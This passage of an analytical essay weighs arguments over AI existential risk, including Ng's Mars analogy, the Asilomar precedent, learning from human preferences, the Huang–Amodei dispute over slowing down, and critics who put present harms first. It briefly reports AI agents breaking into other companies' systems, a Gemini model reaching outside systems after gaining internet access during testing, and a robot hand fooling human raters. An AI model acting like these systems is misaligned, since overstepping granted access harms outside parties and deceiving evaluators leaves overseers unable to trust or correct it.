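The best-known slogan for this position is Andrew Ng's comparison of evil AI to overpopulation on Mars. Ng had helped start Google Brain, a deep-learning group at Google, and in 2015 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", preserves the full comparison. In hundreds of years, Ng said, people might have colonised Mars, pollution might be killing them, and someone might ask how he could fail to care, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and he did not know how to work productively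 on something so distant.

Ng gave a shorter version of the comparison at a San Francisco conference: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (quoted in Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he adds that people have not even landed on Mars yet. He also says that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on a phantom when they should have been preparing for job losses.

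The original version claims that the danger is far off and that nobody knows what to do about it. It is more careful than the short version, which sounds like a claim that the worry is silly. Russell replies mainly to the claim that the danger is far off. He says that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work.

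The time people can wait is the time until the danger arrives minus the time a solution takes. If the danger is 40 years away and a solution takes 10, they can wait 30 years. If a solution takes 40, they have to start today. Uncertainty about the date makes waiting riskier. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI will most likely take 40 years, but gives it a 10% chance of arriving within 10. If nobody starts preparing for another decade, then by that estimate there is a 10% chance that it arrives before any preparation has begun.

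Russell is right that a distant danger can need attention now, but his asteroid comparison makes preparing for it look too easy. We know roughly what to do about an asteroid, which is to measure its path and then build something to deflect it. Ng complained that he could see no equivalent for AI. Russell does propose that the field stop building systems that pursue a fixed objective and find another foundation, but in 2019 this was a proposal for research and far from a design.

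He also attacks the analogy. Nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thinks a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they got there. This is the better of his two replies because it does not depend on any date. Ng compared AI safety to a problem that would arise only after a long series of other successes, and the industry was already working towards them.

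Ng has changed his estimate of when human-level AI might arrive. In an undated interview, Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he said that general intelligence might take hundreds or thousands of years. In a November letter in his newsletter, The Batch (2025), he wrote that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can was "still decades away or longer". He gave practical reasons, saying he would not trust a leading language model on its own to prioritise his calendar, screen job applications or choose his lunch. One of his teams had built a decent application screener, but only after a lot of custom work, and such systems were still bad at learning from doing a particular task repeatedly.

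Forecasters still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, and Ng may be right that it is far off. But a problem that may be only decades away is no longer much like the overpopulation on Mars that Ng compared it to. Governments plan flood defences and pensions over periods that long.

By 2026 Ng was relying on different arguments. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that he said this on Bloomberg TV in September, and that in 2023 he had told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. At that figure, removing the entire risk would save 800 of today's 8 billion people in expectation, so almost any decent medical application would be a better use of the money. His conclusion follows from that figure, but nobody has a method that could tell one in 10 million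 from one in a thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to alarming percentages applies just as well to low estimates like his.

At a summit in New Delhi in October, Ng called the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face a set of engineering problems to be solved (NDTV Profit, *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make*, 2026). He compared AI to aircraft, which engineers made safer by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He also said there was important engineering work to do on keeping AI systems under control. This is a considerable change from 2015, when he could not think of anything productive to do. He still rejects talk of extinction, but he now wants some of the work done that those who talk about extinction have been asking for.

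He also questions the motives behind the warnings. He says companies that call their products dangerous get publicity, impress investors, and may persuade governments to restrict the free models that undercut them. That could well be true of some companies, but Constantin found no sign of coordination in September's wave of warnings, only people copying one another. Firms that sell AI applications have an equally obvious reason to say there is nothing to fear, so the motives on both sides are a poor guide to the size of the risk.

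Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, makes a more personal version of this criticism. In an interview with the French newspaper Libération (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term that is harmless in conversation but damaging when it dominates public debate. He says many of the young people who worry about it are not really engineers and have never developed real products for real people with the discipline that takes. Some of them may fit this description, but Coxon, whose resignation started the argument, had spent three years training large language models.

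The entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan is harder for Russell to answer, because he does not think human-level AI is distant. According to Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan has argued that something like it may already exist. Yet he compares the risk of extinction from AI to the chance that aliens land tomorrow, which he cannot rule out but does not worry about. The point about preparation time does not answer him, since his comparison is about probability. The objection to the Mars analogy answers him at least in part, because people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI and nobody is spending such sums to bring aliens here.

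### DNA and the right moment to worry

Vardi's comparison with DNA, though only a conference remark, deserves attention because biologists did later stop to consider how their discovery might go wrong.

When James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, nobody could cut a gene out of one organism and insert it into another, so a committee on the dangers of genetic engineering would have had nothing to examine. Twenty years later, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues worked out how to insert foreign genes into bacteria, which then copied them. Some biologists became uneasy. The biochemist Paul Berg had already put off a plan to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1974 he and several other leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments until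 they had discussed the risks.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met for that purpose in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and the scientists ruled out a few experiments for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

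Vardi's argument fits the first twenty years of this story, since worrying in 1953 would have achieved very little. But the biologists acted without waiting for anyone to fall ill, within about two years of the new technique, while few laboratories were using it and before there was an industry to object. Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, later said the alarm had been unjustified. The safe record since then does not show whether he was right, because it would look the same if the danger had been imaginary or if the precautions had worked.

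In 2016 it was reasonable to argue about where AI stood on this timeline, because deep learning worked but nobody knew whether it would lead to human-level AI. The claim that AI is still at the stage of 1953 is much harder to defend in 2026, now that companies train agents that have broken into other firms' computers. The biologists had an easier task in one respect. Most of them worked in universities and depended on a few public funders, who could insist on the rules, whereas AI companies compete for customers and investment.

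Conitzer thinks Vardi's point is excellent but supports both sides. Some present fears about AI will prove unfounded, but there will also be dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

The British writer David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change its course easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission that considered the motor car early in the twentieth century and thought its worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. The commission could have imposed almost any rule on the few cars then in use, but it did not foresee smog or the growth of suburbs.

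People who favour applications first tend to stress how little is known about a technology early on, while their critics stress how hard it is to change later. Collingridge accepted both points and advised people to prefer decisions they could reverse, keep alternatives available, and look actively for signs of error. By this advice, research into the risks of human-level AI is an easy choice, because a funder who turns out to be wrong can stop paying for it. Early regulation is clumsy because regulators know too little, and research supplies some of the knowledge they lack. A strict law or a long ban is a harder choice, because the government must already know what to forbid.

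Collingridge's advice assumes that people will survive their mistakes and be able to correct them. That assumption is safe for most technologies, but people who fear losing control of AI reject it in AI's case, so they put more weight on acting early than he did.

### An early project that worked

One early project offers evidence on whether safety research can be useful before anyone knows the design of human-level AI. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily describe in a formula. In the introduction, they linked this difficulty to worries about misaligned AI and cited Bostrom's book as one source of those worries.

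One task was to get a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A separate neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and reinforcement learning then trained the robot to earn high scores. As the robot improved, the person compared new clips and the scores became more accurate.

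The link between scores and choices is a short formula. If clip A has a total score of *a* and clip B a total score of *b*, the network predicts that the person will choose A with probability

*eᵃ* / (*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*)

For example, if the network scores A at 3 and B at 2, it gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chooses B, training raises B's score relative to A's. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written down what a backflip was.

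The researchers tested the method on simulated robots and old Atari games, and OpenAI later applied it to language models. In 2022 the company reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT, released at the end of that year, used the same approach, and learning from human preferences became a standard step in making chatbots.

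This is a clear counterexample to the claim that useful safety work requires knowing the design of the eventual system. Christiano and his colleagues did not know what a commercial language model would look like, but they picked a problem that many designs would share, which is that people find it hard to state exactly what they want. They also ran an experiment, the sort of thing Dietterich was asking for, although it tested a way of controlling AI and had no bearing on whether machines would rapidly improve themselves.

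Supporters of working on applications first can also claim the same project as a success. The researchers worked on systems that existed, measured their results and made something useful, much as Conitzer's colleagues would have advised. One success picked out afterwards doesn't show that early research is usually worthwhile, and more speculative work from the same period has a poorer record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation in Berkeley that had worried about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, concluded at the end of 2020 that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

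It is also uncertain how much the 2017 method lowered the risk of catastrophe. It made language models more helpful and less offensive, which made them much easier to sell and brought more money into the race to build better ones. The method also depends on people correctly judging what they see, as its inventors noticed at the time. Carlsmith's example of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object came from this project. The hand had moved between the camera and the object, which fooled the people comparing clips.

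Christiano does not believe his work solved the problem. He had long expected that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit arm.

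### Huang's objection to slowing down

For most of its history, the case for applications first was about how researchers should spend their time. In September 2026 it also became an argument about how fast companies should develop AI. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow the development of their most advanced models. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that this would not mean halting training or technical progress. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

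Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the company that makes most of the chips used to train AI models, disagreed within a week. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) reports that he urged companies to press on despite the warnings. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'* reports his argument that America should go as fast as it could regardless of anyone else, because its prosperity depends on technological leadership. He did not rest his case on competition with China, as opponents of a slowdown often do. He also said that companies should never ship unsafe products or release them before they are ready.

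That condition brings Huang closer to Amodei than the headlines suggested. Both men think a company should hold back a model that is not safe. They disagree about who should decide whether it is safe, and about whether companies should slow down before they know something is wrong. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports that Huang considers safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one", and thinks companies can move quickly and pause when a system turns out to be unsafe.

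Safety can be both an engineering problem and a legal one. Making a bridge stand up is an engineering problem, but most countries also have laws about bridges because some builders would otherwise use too little steel to save money. Zuckerberg has suggested that competition and the threat of lawsuits already give AI companies enough reason to be careful. That may be true of ordinary accidents, but lawsuits don't deter harm so severe that nobody could sue afterward.

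Huang's rule about shipping also applies too late in the process. Yeni Şafak reports that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, after it accidentally gained internet access. Google was testing the model, as Huang says companies should, and the test itself caused the trouble. A company that takes precautions only when a product is nearly ready for sale would have been no better protected.

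Huang's confidence seems to have grown over the summer. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) recalls that in August Huang advised AI companies to pace themselves if they felt out of control. In September he put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero, whereas even Ng had allowed one chance in 10 million, although over a whole century. Even if the risk through 2030 were zero, that would not be a reason to reject Amodei's proposal, since the extra year or two of alignment work is meant to protect people from whatever companies build next, including after 2030.

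His objection has merit when nobody has defined the slowdown. Amodei's extra time is valuable only if researchers can use it to make progress on alignment, and early safety work gives some reason to hope they can, but no guarantee. The harm from a slowdown also depends on what slows down. If only the most advanced models were delayed, hospitals could keep using the models they already have, but any treatment that only a better model could help find would be delayed too.

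## The case that present harms should come first

Some of the AI industry's fiercest critics make the opposite charge, that people who worry about human-level AI neglect the people existing systems already hurt. They also say the industry is happy to let this happen.

Several of these critics came to the subject by testing products. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. American police were meanwhile using face recognition to find suspects. In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), Buolamwini names Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid among the people falsely arrested because of AI.

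Gebru later helped lead Google's team on AI ethics. She lost that job in 2020 in a dispute over a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the dangers of large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied in a DAIR statement (2023) that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies that use automated systems. They asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

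That May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The editors of *Nature* responded in June with *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, quote the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editors argued that talk of doomsday encouraged countries to race for AI, which helped companies attract investment and weakened calls for regulation. They also argued that it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

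In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. They also say that language models cannot understand or reason at all, so fear of a rogue machine is fantasy. Many researchers reject that claim, but the harms they list do not depend on it.

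### Who gets extra care, and who labels the data

Many American hospitals use software to choose patients for extra help, such as more appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of these programs in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The software did not use patients' race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

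But the hospital spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor. The software therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict illness as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%.

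The labour behind AI is harder to see. Neural networks often learn from examples labelled by people, and companies buy much of this labelling by the piece. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), Kotaro Hara and colleagues tracked 2,676 workers through 3.8 million tasks on Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, such as labelling pictures and transcribing speech. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. These figures include time spent looking for tasks and doing work that customers then refused to pay for. Not all of these tasks served AI, but the marketplace supplied the labels for ImageNet, the photo collection on which deep learning had its first great success.

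Some labelling also harms workers psychologically. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that a filter could learn to keep such material out of ChatGPT. All four workers he interviewed said the job had scarred them. Gebru told Time that people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and that this is part of an effort to hide what is going on.

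People can therefore measure the benefit of work on present harms, as they can with work on applications. The hospital study found a fault, explained it and tested a repair. That favours spending the next pound on hospital software, unless the danger from superintelligence is large enough to make up for the uncertainty.

### Three claims in one complaint

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that catastrophe "sells too well" and makes misinformation, bias and threats to privacy seem trivial. Arguments like this often combine three claims that need different evidence.

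| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Existential risk from AI is too speculative to guide policy | The probability is negligible, or nobody knows enough to choose an action that is better than doing nothing |
| Discussing it takes attention from present harms | Some of that attention would otherwise have gone to present harms, and the discussion does not bring in enough new attention to replace it |
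| Companies promote it to gain prestige or shape regulation | Companies raise the alarm because it benefits them, and the public or lawmakers respond as they hope |

Any of these claims can be true when the others are false. For example, a danger can be real and still distract people from a worse one, and a company can exploit a danger it did not invent.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a superintelligent machine could emerge and cause extinction, but they think this extremely unlikely. They also say that planning around such forecasts is impractical because the unknowns multiply so fast as forecasters look further ahead. A large asteroid could also wipe out humanity, they note, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing a strike because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

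The comparison with asteroids does little to support putting present harms first. Governments can spend modestly on asteroids because astronomers have found nearly all of those more than a kilometre wide that come near the Earth, and none of those they have found is due to hit it this century. Governments still pay for the search, and NASA spent more than $300 million on a mission that changed a small asteroid's orbit in 2022. Nobody has made an equivalent measurement of the risk from AI, so the low spending on asteroids is a poor model for how much to spend on it.

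*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the German and Swiss campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that polls of experts about human-level AI collect opinions, whereas the probability of a coin landing heads comes from repeated trials. Treating the two alike, it argues, is false precision, a complaint that Narayanan and Kapoor share. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that forecasters favour dangers with short causal chains that are easy to model. They describe a longer route to collapse, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and nobody can then deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible as catastrophe from misaligned AI.

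They may be right about that, but their example is at least as speculative as the one they criticise. Each step is a guess about politics, and there is no record of repeated trials for the whole sequence. If policymakers should still take it seriously, then uncertainty alone isn't a reason to ignore misaligned AI. Their point works better as an argument for considering more kinds of catastrophe.

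### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues state the complaint about attention as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk about existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, puts technology executives in charge of the policy debate, lets companies frame that debate around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. If both premises are true, then talk about existential risk does distract people from present harm.

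They then ask whether each effect exists and whether talk of existential risk causes it.

| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Does the talk cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment has grown; funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence that it does; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate policy debates and favour self-regulation | Partly; they are prominent, but so are academics and others | Probably not; rich industries have long had this influence |
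| Companies frame the debate around future risks | Little evidence that they do so consistently | Doubtful; companies also restrict discussion of risks |
| Politicians legislate mainly for future AI | Mostly no; recent American measures also cover deepfakes, fraud and bias | The evidence points the other way |

The second row is doubtful because the tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about their products, but usually by playing down the risks. On the third row, Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, since present embarrassment hurts a brand. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety. A company that wanted the public to worry about the future would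 have had little reason to prevent such warnings.

The evidence for the last row comes largely from California. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. This shows that warnings about catastrophe did not dominate the state's laws. But legislators, staff and campaigners spent months on the vetoed bill, and some of them might otherwise have spent that time on housing or hospital software.

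Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as it stands. More investment in AI could pay for work on both kinds of harm, and a company that frightens the public about the future may face stricter rules now. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, a laboratory worried about bias might spend its time removing prejudiced material from its training data, which might not reduce existential risk.

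Their analysis deals well with the *Nature* editorial's version of the argument but hardly touches a simpler one. Richards and colleagues say that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers can think about only so many problems. If that is right, talk about extinction could displace other work even if no company profits and no executive dominates anything. They also describe a direct conflict, in which limits on publishing the inner workings of AI models might help prevent a dangerous system from spreading but would make it harder for outsiders to inspect models or compete with the largest companies.

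One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru and Bender responded to. This affiliation is a reason to check the evidence, most of which dates from 2023 and 2024, but it does not determine whether the argument is sound.

### Häggström's replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who says his heart is mostly with the people worried about existential risk, treats it as a question of fact whether attention to one field displaces attention to another. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he imagines two neighbouring fields that share a pool of attention. If the pool is fixed, whatever one field gains, the other loses. But publicity for one field may enlarge the pool, and some of the new attention may spill over to the other.

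Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, 80 about present harms and 20 about extinction. If the total stays the same and articles about extinction rise to 50, articles about present harms fall to 50. If alarm about extinction instead doubles the total to 200 and takes half of them, present harms get 100 articles, 20 more than before, though their share falls from 80% to 50%. A campaigner against biased software could then reasonably feel crowded out while getting more coverage than before.

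Which case is closer to reality is an empirical question. Häggström cites two early studies that suggest attention to present harms grew. He says only that they make it premature to be certain of the opposite.

He also noticed that the complaints mostly run in one direction. He had expected each camp to accuse the other of taking attention away from it, but he found few people worried about extinction who wanted the other side to be quiet. He may be right, but people whose subject already gets the attention have less reason to complain.

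His more important reply is that the dispute depends on whether the danger is real. If it is a ghost story, as the AI critic Meredith Whittaker has called it, money spent on it is wasted even if it takes nothing from other work. If it is real, it needs attention even if other work gets less. The distraction argument is incomplete because showing that one subject draws attention from another doesn't show which should have it.

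Suppose moving a government's money from present harms to alignment research would cause 1,000 deaths, for instance through worse medical care. By the same arithmetic as in the donor's choice, the research would save 1,000 lives if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 8 million. If that chance is 5%, the research would have to reduce it by one part in 400,000. If it is one in 10 million, as Ng puts it, even eliminating the risk would not save that many. So the move could still be justified despite the deaths, but only for someone who believes both that the danger is substantial and that the research would reduce it.

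The AlgorithmWatch writers object to calculations in which a nearly infinite number of future people outweighs any present concern, but this calculation, like the donor's, counts only people alive today. Häggström similarly advises people on his side to talk less about distant generations and more about the chance that everyone alive could die.

Their appeal to rights is harder to answer. If rights come first, a government may not let a biased program deny sick people care, even if the savings would do more good elsewhere. This argument is persuasive when the government itself uses the program, and it can usually stop doing so without cutting anyone's research budget. The argument helps less when an agency must decide what its ten investigators look into, since being killed by a machine would violate people's rights too.

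### What a company's interest proves

The critics' suspicions about companies are reasonable. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the American government should issue licences to those it trusted to train AI models. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* quotes Emad Mostaque, then head of a rival company, calling such licences "a kinda moat". A large company can pay for lawyers and safety tests that a small one can't afford, and warnings of extinction make strict licences easier to defend. The warnings also help to promote the companies' products by making them seem more powerful.

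This explains only some of what companies have done. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk, although it addressed the danger they were supposedly using to win regulation. Perhaps they wanted rules of their own design, or wanted the prestige of warning about the danger without any rules. Either is possible, but a theory that fits support for regulation and opposition to it equally well is hard to test.

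Even if companies warn of the risk out of self-interest, that does not make the risk smaller. Smoking caused cancer when tobacco companies had an interest in denying it, and it would have done so if they had profited from admitting it. A company's interest does affect how much its warning should count as evidence. Suppose someone puts the danger at 5% and then hears a company warn of it. If the company would be equally likely to give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 5%. If a warning from someone else is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the estimate should rise to about 14%. Self-interest can therefore make a company's warning useless as evidence, but it does not weaken the other evidence.

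Price and Connelly think institutions should ignore attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on those people's credibility. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Price and Connelly admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the engineers were familiar with the part that failed, while nobody has yet built human-level AI. They have both directed a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so they have a stake in this debate too.

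In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable guides to it, and points out that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong. He has a fair point about insiders, because knowing how to train a language model does not make someone an expert on how governments, armies or economies would respond to it. But his argument would also discount insiders who say there is nothing to fear, and some of the warnings come from people such as Bengio who do not run AI companies.

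Another way to judge companies' sincerity is by what they do. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) says that if the executives who signed the extinction statement believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut their data centres at once. Buolamwini, in a book extract published in AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, says they could show commitment by not releasing the tools they claim to fear. Executives can answer that the danger lies in later models, or that a less careful rival would take their place. Neither answer is absurd, but both allow the company to carry on, so it is fair to ask for more evidence of sincerity than a signed statement.

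### Whose risks count

The critics' deepest disagreement is about power. In an October 2026 essay in Prospect, Ball argues that replies to people like Coxon and Hubinger should address the framing of the debate more than the probabilities. Bender tells him that the press treats industry insiders as experts whether they predict paradise or extinction, and labels everyone else "sceptics". Ball also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that regulations built around a future fantasy would "lose sight of where the real power lies".

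On this view, asking whether bias matters more than extinction ignores that the people making the comparison aren't neutral. The Black patients in Obermeyer's study had no say in what the software predicted, and Kenyan labellers do not sit on panels about the future of humanity. When the people who own the machines also define the dangers, they are likely to focus on dangers that call for their own expertise and overlook those that threaten their income or authority.

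People worried about existential risk have had money and political access. Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. A fellowship it paid for placed an adviser in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This evidence does not show what the adviser changed, and advocates for every cause try to get close to legislators.

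The same paper accuses the industry of treating superintelligence as destiny, which leaves citizens to discuss how to control it but not whether to build it. This describes some executives well but hardly fits Coxon, who wants a ban on making models more capable. Gebru and Torres reach a similar conclusion from the other side of the debate, urging researchers not to try to build AGI and to work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. They also trace the ambition to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Häggström dismisses this as digging for grievances, and he is right that a belief with ugly origins can still be true. But he too speculates about why his opponents believe what they do, which is no better as evidence about AI than the history of eugenics. He suggests that people used to thinking about privileged and marginalised groups find it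 hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everybody.

The argument about power applies even if the extinction risk is real. A company that believes its product has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone has no obvious right to decide on its own to take that chance, and the people it might kill include those already harmed by its current products. The argument cannot establish how large the risk is, and a more representative group in charge of AI policy would still have to find that out.

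## The case that advanced AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who object to putting percentages on the risk of extinction, also worry about inequality and concentrated power. But they go further than most critics of the AI industry by offering a general account of why advanced AI will probably stay under human control. The Knight First Amendment Institute published this account, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025.

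Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it is like electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously, but over decades and through people's choices. In an autumn 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say AI will "only" be as important as the industrial revolution.

Some people object to the label "normal." In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, interviewer Yascha Mounk tells Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects to calling the automation of most human work normal. These are fair objections to the word, but the argument depends on two other claims, that AI's effects will come slowly enough for people to adjust and that people can keep capable systems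 from gaining dangerous power. If both are true, people will survive the first serious failures and learn from them, and the charge that a focus on practical uses neglects the risks is much weaker.

### Why a better model does not change everything at once

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into stages that run at different speeds.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
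|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model | Computing costs, and a tendency to crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the method into products | Unreliable results, costly mistakes, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | Habits, existing routines and the time it takes to learn the risks |
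| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | The structure of firms, social norms and laws |

For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners saved very little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

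Products are slow to develop when mistakes are dangerous. DeepMind's program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Driverless cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because nobody could let cars crash millions of times on real roads while the software was still bad.

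Epic, an American hospital-software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, and a doctor who has done that doesn't need the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep hospitals and regulators cautious. But the example also counts against their view, since hospitals were already using the tool when outsiders discovered how bad it was.

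Narayanan and Kapoor also think people exaggerate how quickly AI has spread. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it only occasionally, so workers used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The situation had not changed dramatically by May 2026, when they replied to Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Thompson, a journalist who thinks AI's dangers are far from normal, agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs. American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable.

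This is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment but much weaker evidence against danger. A criminal who wants to use AI does not have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in their reply to Thompson. They have never argued that slow adoption will stop misuse, and their case on misuse depends on their second claim.

### Keeping power from capable systems

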